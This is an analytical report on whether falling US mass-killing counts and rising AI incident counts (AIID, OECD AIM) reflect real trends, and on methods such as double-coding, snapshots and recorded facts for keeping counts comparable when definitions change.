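The 17 mass killings were the fewest for any year since the database began. Fox confirmed in USA Today's *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real* that 2025 ended with the lowest total since at least 2006, but gave no final number. The Gun Violence Archive's total also fell, from 690 in 2021, the highest since it began in 2013, to 407 in 2025, according to *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026).

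| Year | Mass killings, Northeastern | Mass shootings, Gun Violence Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 42 | 647 |
| 2023 | About 28 or 42, depending on the source | 659 |
| 2024 | About 22, or at least 35 | 503 |
| 2025 | 17 by 2 December | 407 |

The uncertain figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from reported percentage declines, which conflict. In *U.S. mass killings are down in 2025*, Boone (2025) reports that, according to Fox, mass killings fell about 24% in 2025 after falling about 20% in 2024, which would mean about 28 in 2023 and 22 in 2024. But Axios reports that the 2025 count was less than half the number at the same point in 2024, which means at least 35 in 2024. Fox's article in USA Today gives a fall of 60% over two years, which implies about 42 in 2023.

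The higher figures are more believable. Slate's *Why Are Mass Shootings on the Rise This Year?* (2023) reported a record pace of about one mass killing a week early in 2023, and the pace would have had to slow sharply for the year to end with only 28. The 24% figure may come from the wrong database. It matches the Gun Violence Archive's fall from 503 in 2024 to 381 by the start of December 2025, though that could be a coincidence.

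Projecting a full year's total from its first months can also mislead. At the early 2023 pace of one mass killing a week, the year would have had about 52, but even the higher estimate for the full year is 42.

Fox told Boone that the drop was probably regression to the mean after a spike in 2018 and 2019. James Densley, who also studies these attacks, added that with a few dozen mass killings a year, "a small change could look like a wave or a collapse". Both warnings are sensible, but regression to the mean explains only part of the fall. Axios counts 629 mass killings since 2006, or about 31 a year. A return to that average would have taken the count from 46 to about 31, but it fell to 17.

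Chance alone does not convincingly explain the rest. If the average had stayed at 31 a year, a count of 17 or fewer would occur less than once in 200 years, and a count of 46 or more about once a century. The probability of both occurring within 20 years is about 1%. Copycat killings would make such extremes somewhat more likely, and a few late discoveries may still raise the total for 2025, but the underlying rate has probably changed during these 20 years.

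Better emergency care may also have kept some attacks out of the count. Densley cited the August 2025 shooting at Annunciation, a Catholic school and church in Minneapolis, where more than 20 people were injured but only two died. He credited the low death toll to responders who controlled the bleeding and to the children's hospitals nearby.

By 21 October 2026, the Rockefeller Institute of Government had counted 518 public attacks since 1966, up from 509 at the end of 2025. Its definition has no minimum number of deaths. The increase suggests at most nine new attacks in almost ten months, and perhaps fewer, because the institute has also been adding older attacks it had missed. It counted 16 attacks in 2023 and six in 2024, but describes the long-term trend as still rising. Two low years at the end of a series that began in 1966 do little to change its slope.

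### Why agreement between different definitions is evidence

An error in one database can create a trend there but not in another that works differently. If Fox's team became stricter about which deaths were intentional, Northeastern's count would fall but the Gun Violence Archive's would not. Real changes can also affect the two counts differently. If surgeons saved more people with gunshot wounds, Northeastern's count would fall but the Archive's would not, because it includes the wounded. If killers switched from guns to knives, the Archive's count would fall but Northeastern's would stay the same.

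These two databases also have few events in common. In 2022 Northeastern recorded 42 mass killings, 36 of them with guns, and the Archive recorded 647 mass shootings. Even if all 36 were on both lists, they would make up less than 6% of the Archive's total. A chance drop in the number of the deadliest attacks could therefore hardly change the Archive's count. The fall in that count from 690 to 407 is also far too large to be due to chance, since the difference of 283 is more than eight times its standard error of 33.

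Agreement between two sources is less informative when they use similar definitions. The FBI's list of attacks with at least four deaths and the Mother Jones list covered nearly the same kind of event, so their similarity was a check on how thorough each search was. It could not show whether the same trend would appear with a lower death threshold or with family killings included.

Shared sources are a bigger concern for Northeastern and the Archive. Both rely partly on news reports, so both could miss more events if local newspapers closed. But closures are unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 40% in two years, because police and ambulances still respond to a shooting with four victims. Axios notes that violent crime in major cities has also been declining since its pandemic peak, and police homicide figures do not depend on newspaper coverage.

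The databases disagree on when the violence peaked. Northeastern's highest year is 2019, before the pandemic, and the Archive's is 2021. The worst year therefore depends on the definition, but the fall after 2023 appears under both definitions.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. From 2023 to 2025, mass killings fell by about 60% if Fox's figure is right, and the Archive's count of mass shootings fell by 38%. But there were only about 42 mass killings in 2023 and 17 in 2025. Allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate of mass killings could have fallen by anywhere from roughly 29% to 77%, so it may have fallen no faster than the rate of mass shootings.

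## What rising AI incident counts show

Counts of mass killings have fallen since 2023, but both main databases of AI incidents have grown. The most quoted figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A chapter of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It also gives monthly figures for the OECD's monitor (AIM), which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and had a six-month average of 326.

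### Four editions of the AI Index

| Edition | Database used | Latest year counted | Incidents in that year | Incidents in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 | Not stated |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 | 93 |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 | 149 |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 | 233 |

The figures of 93 and 149 are calculated from the percentage rises that the Index printed, 32.3% and 56.4%.

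The Index changed its source after the 2023 edition. Ngo (2023), in *Technical AI Ethics*, used the AIAAIC repository and left out 2022 because the repository's editors take a long time to vet submissions. A year later, Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, used the AIID and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote. The AIID's count rose from fewer than 100 incidents for 2021 to 123 for 2023. Joining the two editions into one series would instead show a fall from 260 to 123, entirely because of the change of source. AIAAIC also collects controversies. One of Ngo's examples is the launch of Midjourney, an image generator that critics accused of copying artists' work, and this launch is hard to describe as a single harmful event.

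The count for 2023 also changed, from 123 in the 2024 edition to 149, an increase of 21%. The later figure is implied by the rise reported in *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025). According to a footnote, the AIID keeps adding incidents from previous years.

The count for 2024 is 233 in both of the last two editions, even though contributors have kept adding cases from that year, so Stanford HAI may have reused the earlier figure. If so, the 55% rise compares two first counts, which is the fairer method, as it is for mass killings. The previous edition's 56.4% compared a first count with a revised one. First counts alone went from 123 to 233 to 362, so growth slowed from 89% to 55%, although the two published percentages make it look steady.

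The figure for 2025 is already too low. Atherton lists the incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. Of the 122 numbered 1471 to 1592, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and 10 earlier, while three have no date. Those 37 would raise the 2025 total to about 399. TechRound, a technology news site, reported a lower total of 346 from a review by the publication Cybernews, which probably looked at the database before Stanford HAI did.

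### The latest counts from 2026

The AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers incidents in the order that editors add them, so the numbers show how fast the database is growing. The ranges of incident numbers below come from Atherton's roundups for August to October 2025, November to January and May to July, and from the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

| Period | Incident numbers | Added |
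|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The last period is two weeks longer than the others. Adjusted for that, the rate of additions to the AIID was about 180 incidents every three months, nearly 80% higher than a year earlier. The counts are based on when incidents were entered, so the increase includes old cases. Nearly 40% of the dated incidents in Atherton's list happened before 2026.

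AIM is growing faster. The OECD's page listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 at the start of December, an increase of roughly 1,000 a month. That figure is not comparable with Stanford HAI's average of 326 a month, which covers only incidents. In the spring, incidents made up 63% of AIM's records. At that share, the autumn pace would be about 630 incidents a month, nearly twice Stanford HAI's average, though some of the additions may be older events that the OECD has reclassified.

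The share of records labelled as incidents may also have fallen. Of 17 records from the first two days of December, AIM's software labelled eight as incidents and nine as hazards. Seven of the hazards were warnings or forecasts, including Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction and a prediction that AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by $500 trillion. Four of the eight incidents were about lawsuits or a settlement. One concerned the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025. AIM dated this record 2 December 2026 because a Croatian novelist's books were among those copied. Seventeen records are too few to estimate the mix for a whole year, but they show that a court case can add to the count long after the harm occurred.

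A single story may also have raised the January peak. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users create sexualised images of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. With a four-day window, AIM could easily have recorded each of these events as a separate incident.

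### Possible breaks in the two series

| When | Database | Change | Probable effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AIM | The OECD published its definitions of incident and hazard | Unknown |
| November 2024 | AIM | Language models replaced older machine-learning methods | Unknown; the OECD is reclassifying earlier events |
| January 2025 or later | AIM | The OECD began using a newer model to group similar events | Probably fewer duplicates |
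| By December 2026 | AIM | The software could label events "complementary information" or "beneficial use" | Probably fewer incidents and hazards |
| 2026 | AIID | Editors published a detailed guide to what counts | Unknown |
| May–July 2026 | AIID | An editor searched backward for older cases | More incidents, mostly in earlier months and years |

The OECD's description of its method gives a date for only one change, November 2024. The third row is an inference. The OECD says its current steps have been in use "since November 2024", but they include o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so at least one step must have changed after that date.

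The fourth row is based on AIM's explanations of its labels. In December 2026, these ruled out "complementary information", meaning updates on past incidents or responses to them. The OECD's method page does not mention this category. If the software now removes follow-up stories that it used to count, AIM's figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The Anthropic settlement suggests that the software still counts some of them.

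Either the news feed changed too or one of the two descriptions of it is wrong. When the OECD launched the monitor, it said the supplier scanned 150,000 news sources. According to the method page, the supplier processes 150,000 articles a day. The method page also gives AIM's output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

Stanford HAI's chart of AIM runs from 2020 to January 2026, so it spans the November 2024 break. The effect of that break on the chart depends on how many earlier events the OECD had reclassified by early 2026. The AIID's rise from 2024 to 2025 spans none of the breaks in the table, so the AIID is the better series to examine closely.

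### What could account for the 55% rise

Changes in exposure, harm per use, the share of incidents found and the share that meets the inclusion rule must together account for the 1.55 ratio between the incident counts.

Exposure grew by much more than that, at least for the systems with usable data. ChatGPT had about 2.6 times as many weekly users on average in 2025 as in 2024, assuming steady growth between the dates for which Mengesha and colleagues give figures. Self-driving cars in the United States covered about 3.3 times as many miles. If AIID incidents had grown at the same rate as ChatGPT's users, they would have risen from 233 in 2024 to about 600 in 2025. But many incidents involve fake images and videos, and there is no comparable figure for the number people make.

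Researchers have been able to measure harm per use in two cases, crashes per mile and harmful replies in conversations about self-harm, and it fell by a little over 40% in both. Harm per deepfake may have risen. Booth notes that deepfake incidents increased as the technology became more convincing and easier to use, so each fake may now deceive more people.

The share of incidents that are found is the least certain factor. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, but did not estimate how much. In both editions, Reuel similarly attributed the increase to wider use and greater awareness. Faster data entry probably explains little of the rise, because editors are still finding many cases from 2025, as they did for 2023.

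Limits on editors' time may even have held the count down. The AIID added between 101 and 109 incidents in each of three successive quarters up to April 2026, although AIM's count peaked in the middle of that period. The steady pace suggests that the editors were adding about as many incidents as they could handle. If so, the count might not have shown a doubling of harms.

The inclusion rule is hard to assess because the AIID has kept its short definition broad while developing its detailed criteria. The rule covers alleged harm, and often alleged AI involvement. About three in ten titles in Atherton's list describe the AI involvement as "purported", as with a supposedly cloned voice in an extortion call. As people become familiar with deepfakes, they may blame AI for scams they would once have blamed on an ordinary impersonator. Editors applying the same rule would then accept more cases.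 To measure this, someone would have to have editors reassess a sample of old reports and check whether their decisions had changed.

Other sources offer a rough check on the combined result.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents, first counts | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| Reported crashes of automated vehicles | 537 | 1,021 | +90% |
| Estimated harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million | +67% |
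| FBI complaints about investment fraud of all kinds | 48,000 | 73,000 | +52% |
| Surveyed organisations reporting an AI incident | 8% | 8% | None |

The first three comparisons with the AIID suggest that its rise is not far out of proportion to the change in actual harm to people. Each is weak evidence on its own, because most investment fraud complaints do not mention AI and the chatbot estimate relies on one company's data. But none of them depends on how many news stories volunteers submit to the AIID.

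The survey in the last row, by the AI Index and McKinsey, appears to show the opposite. Stanford HAI reports that affected organisations had more incidents each, because the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The remaining 28% in 2024 and 21% in 2025 presumably had six or more incidents or did not know how many. If most of them had six or more, the average could have fallen. The survey also covered only organisations, so it would miss a pensioner who lost money to a fake advertisement.

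### Which kinds of incident increased

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, the share of AIID incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of incidents. The shares of incidents caused by humans and caused intentionally also rose, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

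AI system failures can become more numerous even as their share of incidents falls. If such failures had gone from 30% of the 123 incidents first counted for 2023 to 15% of the 362 for 2025, their number would have risen from 37 to 54. Among the other categories, reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, increased eightfold from 2022, according to Booth. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

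The change in the mix of harms can raise the number of recorded incidents. People who make fake videos of celebrities want as many viewers as possible, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Suppose a database records 10% of harmful fake videos and 1% of unfair hiring decisions. In the first year there are 1,000 of each, and the database records 110 incidents. In the second year there are 1,500 videos and 500 hiring decisions, and it records 155. That is a rise of 41%, although the total number of harms and the share of each type recorded have stayed the same.

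Conclusions about the mix of incidents also depend on the classifier. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker listed false or misleading information as another category whose share was rising every year, but the current version does not. The most likely reason is that misinformation incidents fell in 2025, as Booth reports, but the tracker also changed between versions and now rates severity for 13 kinds of harm, up from ten.

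The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a low standard for severity, because the two experts in its pilot study agreed only weakly on it. The growth of image, voice and video generation is better supported. Journalists reporting on a fake video nearly always mention that it was a video, and Cybernews, which grouped the 2025 incidents separately, attributed 179 of 346 to deepfakes. The growing share of intentional harm is less certain, because it depends on what a model infers about people's motives. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the trends indicative and says they need further checking.

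### Two readings of the rise

One interpretation is that harm from AI is real and growing, and that the counts understate it. They almost certainly do understate it. American regulators' reports of automated-vehicle crashes in 2025 outnumber the AIID's first count of all incidents that year by nearly three to one. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting in the world covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

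A large undercount does not show how fast harms grew, though. The burden grew by 55% only if the share of harms that reached the AIID and met its rule was about the same in both years. If that share fell, the burden grew faster. This could happen if editors ran short of time or journalists stopped covering familiar scams.

The counts may instead largely follow attention and adoption, which are separate explanations and need different evidence. If adoption is responsible, the additional harm is real, but each use of AI is no more dangerous than before. The data on crashes and chatbots fit the adoption explanation well. A regulator deciding whether a product is getting safer should look at harm per use, while a fraud unit deciding how many investigators to hire should look at total harm.

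If attention explains the rise, journalists and contributors must be recording a larger share of harms each year. This is plausible for AIM, which the OECD calls a "media discourse monitor". The OECD notes on AIM's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so total AI news must have grown faster than incidents. Heavier coverage could therefore account for AIM's whole rise, but it may not, because much of the extra news may be about share prices and new products. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is suitably cautious. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining.

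Attention explains the AIID's rise less well. If growing interest in AI were increasing reports in every category, reports of misinformation and discrimination should have risen in 2025 along with the rest, but Booth found that both decreased. Journalists may have lost interest in those subjects, so attention could still have affected the count by shifting between topics. But the independent figures for crashes, chatbots and fraud rose by about as much as the AIID's total or more, which would be unlikely if most of the AIID's increase came from better coverage. Adoption probably explains more of the rise than attention does, though for deepfakes, the largest group, neither the number of attempts nor the share that reaches the news is known.

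## Keeping counts comparable when definitions change

A database can change its inclusion rule and still give a usable trend if someone can work out what the old rule would have counted after the change. The most reliable way to make this possible is to record the facts of each event in enough detail to apply any rule later. If that detail is missing, editors can apply both rules to the same events for a year and use the result to convert other years. Publishing several counts and saving dated copies of the data take very little work, but they help less in repairing a series.

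### Recording facts instead of labels

Analysts can recount a whole series under a new definition if each entry records the numbers killed and wounded, the setting, the time and the killer's relationship to the victims. An entry with only the label "mass shooting" doesn't show whether the event still qualifies. The Congressional Research Service used recorded details like these to produce twelve different counts from one set of records.

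*Advancing Mass Shooting Research To Inform Practice* (2020) describes a review of 44 studies by the National Institute of Justice, a research agency in the US Justice Department. Of these studies, 48% required at least four people to die by gunfire in a public place, and more than a third required only several deaths. Researchers and police officers the institute consulted in 2018 wanted a common definition without a fixed minimum number of victims, because they thought the attacker's intent mattered more than the death toll.

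The institute also wants all databases to record the same kinds of information. This is the more useful proposal, because criminologists have disagreed about the threshold for decades and may never settle it. If a database records deaths, injuries and evidence of intent separately, one researcher can use it to count attacks with four deaths and another can use it to count failed attempts.

This works only if the database includes events that don't meet today's rule, and Mother Jones never collected such events for the years before 2013. Editors should also keep the cases they reject, since a looser rule might later include some of them. Kumar and colleagues, who compile the Agent Incident Registry, keep a separate file of 52 leads they could not source and exclude it from all their statistics. They also mark a fact as unknown when the source doesn't mention it, so that readers don't mistake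 missing information for a zero.

For an AI incident, the useful facts include the number and kind of victims, the system's name and version, and the countries of the developer, the server and the victims. Editors also need separate dates for when the harm began, when someone discovered it and when the public learned of it. With these details, an analyst could count the Medicare breach in June or September, and in Australia or the United States, depending on the question.

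### Counting the same events under both rules

Double-coding means classifying the same events under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose a database's editors count 200 AI incidents in a year under the old rule and 260 under the new one, a ratio of 1.3. The next year they use only the new rule and count 312. Dividing by 1.3 gives 240, roughly what the count would have been under the old rule, so the rise is 20%. Someone who compared 312 with 200 would report a rise of 56%.

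Comparing the two new-rule counts, 260 and 312, also gives an increase of 20%. The ratio is more useful for a longer series because the editors can multiply every earlier year's count by 1.3 without rereading the old reports.

The figure of 240 is an estimate. If the new rule accepts everything the old one did plus some extra events, and the mix of events stays the same, the margin of sampling error is about 22 either way, so the rise is probably between 9% and 31%. If the editors had double-coded only 50 events, the margin would be about 39, and the rise could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%.

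The ratio of old-rule to new-rule counts can change from year to year if the mix of incidents changes. Suppose the old rule required actual harm and the new one also admits near misses. The first year had 200 harmful incidents and 60 near misses, so the ratio was 200 to 260. The second year again had 200 harmful incidents, but 112 near misses, perhaps because companies began to publish more of their test results. Applying the first year's ratio to the second year's total of 312 gives 240, but the old rule would have counted 200, the same as the year before. The editors could discover this by double-coding a sample from the second year too.

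### The change in cause-of-death codes

Health statisticians have long used double-coding when they revise the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the system for sorting deaths by cause. The United States moved from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onward. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) classified 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, under both revisions. They then divided the number of deaths from each cause under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives the final ratios on its page *Comparability ratio*.

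| Cause of death | Final ratio | Effect of the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6974 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as a result of another illness and choose that illness instead |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5812 | Any mention of Alzheimer's is enough, where ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis |
| Homicide | 1.0020 | Almost no net change |

Without conversion, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have appeared to fall by about 30% in 1999. Homicide statistics could be compared across the change without conversion. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a category was unaffected, because deaths moved into the category may have offset deaths moved out of it.

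The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* shows how conversion can remove a false rise. Wisconsin's raw counts of deaths from septicemia, a severe blood infection, increase by 18%, from about 318 in 1998 to 376 in 1999. Conversion raises the 1998 count to 379.

Double-coding was possible because statisticians had kept the causes that doctors wrote on each death certificate as well as the final code, so software could process the same entries under the new rules. The software rejected about a fifth of the records, and staff had coded few of those by hand in time for the 2001 report. That may be why the ratio for motor vehicle deaths rose from 0.85 in the early figures to 0.95 in the final ones.

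For Alzheimer's disease, the 1996 ratio was out of date by 1998. Under ICD-9, coders recorded 21,397 deaths from Alzheimer's in 1996 and another 11,877 from presenile dementia, nearly all of which ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's. By 1998, recorded deaths from Alzheimer's had grown by 6% and those from presenile dementia by 32%. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio had therefore risen from 1.55 to at least 1.69. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 Alzheimer's count gives about 35,300 deaths, while the new rules would have given about 38,400. The difference of 3,100 would look like a sudden increase in 1999.

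The CDC also warns that the ratios may not apply to a particular age group, race or sex, because each group has its own mix of causes. Similarly, a ratio calculated from all AI incidents could be badly wrong for chatbots alone.

### The FBI's two definitions of rape

In 2013 the FBI began using a new definition of rape, after more than 80 years with the old one. The old definition covered only the forcible rape of women and girls. The new one covers victims of either sex and more kinds of assault, and it requires lack of consent rather than force.

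The FBI's *Rape addendum* compares the two definitions using detailed police records from 2013. The old definition gave 26,994 offences and the revised one 38,250, or 41.7% more. The comparison counts the same 26,994 rapes of women and girls under both definitions, so it can't show whether dropping the requirement of force added any cases. The records also came from only about a third of the police agencies that report to the FBI.

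An FBI table, *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants*, gives national figures under both definitions from 2013 onward.

| Definition | 2012 | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85,141 | 82,109 | 98,213 |
| Revised | Not available | 113,695 | 139,815 |

Joining the 2012 count of reported rapes under the old definition to the 2013 count under the revised one would show a rise of 34%, although the count under the old definition fell by nearly 4%. By 2019, the joined series would show a rise of 64% since 2012, compared with 15% under the old definition. The same table's total for violent crime uses the old definition of rape throughout, and it fell by 4.0% in 2013. Switching to the revised definition that year would have reduced the fall to 1.4%.

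Each police agency counted in the two rows reported under only one definition, according to *Indicator 5.2.1*, a page by the US General Services Administration. The FBI estimated the agency's other figure from the proportions in the detailed records, so the rows are not the result of double-coding. Because both rows depend on the same conversion, agreement between their trends is weak evidence that the conversion is right. The FBI also had to combine agencies that had switched with others whose computer systems could not yet handle the new definition. ICD-10, by contrast, applied to every American death from the start of 1999. Maintainers of AI databases would do better to follow that example and make any rule changes on 1 January.

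### Several counts, dated copies and marked breaks

Publishing counts under two or three definitions lets readers see whether a trend depends on the choice of definition. It doesn't let them convert one count into another, and publishers have to keep the counts separate. The Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reproduces an FBI notice that the bureau's statistics website had mistakenly added together the counts under two definitions of rape. The mistake overstated the number of rapes from 2017 to 2023 by 455,040, or 51%.

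The mistake also reversed the trend. The website's count rose by 14% between 2017 and 2023, from 174,975 to 198,687, while the corrected count fell by 8%, from 130,236 to 120,437. The FBI decided to show counts under only the old definition for years before 2013, under both definitions for 2013 to 2017, and under only the revised definition for later years.

A snapshot is a copy of the whole database on a particular day. With one from each year, an analyst can compare each year's first count with those of other years and see which entries the editors later added, merged or relabelled. Allmendinger and colleagues used snapshots of the AIID from 1 September 2026 and of the AIAAIC and AIM databases from 8 September. A snapshot should also include the written rules in force that day and, if software sorted the entries, the name of the model and its instructions.

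The clearest way to mark a series break on a chart is to leave a gap in the line and explain the break beside it. People who reused Mother Jones's data often dropped its written warning, but someone who copies a chart will usually copy the gap too.

### Testing every new classifier on the same records

Before switching to a new language model or set of instructions, editors can measure how it would change the count by testing it on a fixed set of reports that people have already classified. They should compare the number of incidents each version finds as well as its accuracy.

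Suppose the test set has 1,000 reports, of which people judged 300 to be incidents. The old model finds 230 of these and wrongly accepts 20 other reports, for a total of 250. The new model finds 285 and wrongly accepts 15, for a total of 300. The new model makes a third as many mistakes, but it would raise the published count by 20% on the day it came into use.

One run of each model is not enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Allmendinger and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, code a fixed 10% sample of incidents over three runs. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 for the type of risk but ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that had deployed the system. An editor who ran each model only once might mistake variation of that size for the effect of a new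 model.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. One assembled in 2022 would contain few convincing fake videos, so a model could pass it and still misjudge most of today's incidents. Editors can add a new batch of test reports each year and report the results for each batch separately. They should keep the test reports out of the instructions they give the model, or it may do better on the test than on new incidents.

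### How the Agent Incident Registry defines its unit

The Agent Incident Registry already follows much of this advice. It counts records, each covering one event, one attack campaign, one coordinated security warning or one distinct software weakness, regardless of the number of victims. A weakness and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They kept a list of every merger, so anyone who prefers a different unit can undo the mergers and recount, and they never reassign a record's number.

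They make no claim about how common agent failures are. Their tests show that the share of records with actual harm depends too much on who publishes to measure the risk of using an agent. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. Leaving out that website raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

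Even this registry would not support every recount. It doesn't record the country of an incident, so counting incidents by country would mean going back to every source, and some sources may not mention a country. Its dates also vary in precision, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked.

### When the reports lack the facts

Editors can't apply a new rule to a fact that nobody recorded, and guessing can create a trend. Suppose a database holds 100 scams from each of two years, and half of each year's scams had at least ten victims. The editors then decide to count only scams with at least ten victims. News reports gave the number of victims for 40 of the scams in the first year and 60 in the second, because journalists had begun to ask. If large and small scams were equally likely to have a published number, the editors will find 20 large scams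 in the first year and 30 in the second, a rise of 50%, even though there were actually 50 in both years.

The editors can avoid this by giving a range. The counts are 20 and 30 if none of the scams with missing numbers were large, and 80 and 70 if all of them were. The data therefore cannot show whether large scams became more or less common. Reading more articles may narrow the range, but for an old scam the number may not exist.

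Missing dates also make yearly counts harder to compare. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the database's date for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings. Their conclusions held with either kind of date, but a chart by year would be more sensitive to the choice.

### Repairs that AI databases can use now

The AIID and the OECD could immediately publish dated copies of their data and mark known breaks on their charts. Double-coding would also take little work for AIM, because software does the sorting. The OECD could run its old and new methods on the same few months of news and publish both counts. It is now reclassifying earlier events, which makes the series more consistent, but readers can measure the break only if the OECD also keeps the old labels.

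Double-coding takes more work at the AIID, where people make the decisions. Its editors could take a few hundred submissions from 2024 and judge them again under the 2026 guide. The sample would need to include rejected submissions, because accepted ones can show only whether the rule has become stricter, not whether it has become looser.

Recording every important fact is the most effective fix, but it is also the hardest for AI databases because most of their information comes from news stories. A common reporting form would help with future incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with fields for the name and version of the model, who or what was affected, and the dates on which the incident started, was detected and ended. The person reporting marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct the details in follow-up reports under the same incident number.

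The template's end date is the day the system returned to normal. That suits a chatbot with a faulty update, but in the Dutch benefits scandal the harm to children in foster care continued after officials stopped using the algorithm. Existing forms also differ in which victims they cover. The European Commission's form mainly covers users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of people and organisations. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is not a user, so the two forms could lead to different victim counts for the same crash.

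AI agents create records that journalists don't normally see. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that companies keep system documentation, details of the tools an agent used and logs of what it did, and give investigators access on request. They want these records mainly to find the causes of incidents, but investigators could also use the logs to determine later whether several break-ins came from one run of a model or from many.

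Logs and templates don't help with an incident that nobody reports to an authority. If a cloned-voice scam appears only in two local newspaper articles, its database entry can contain only what the journalists found out.
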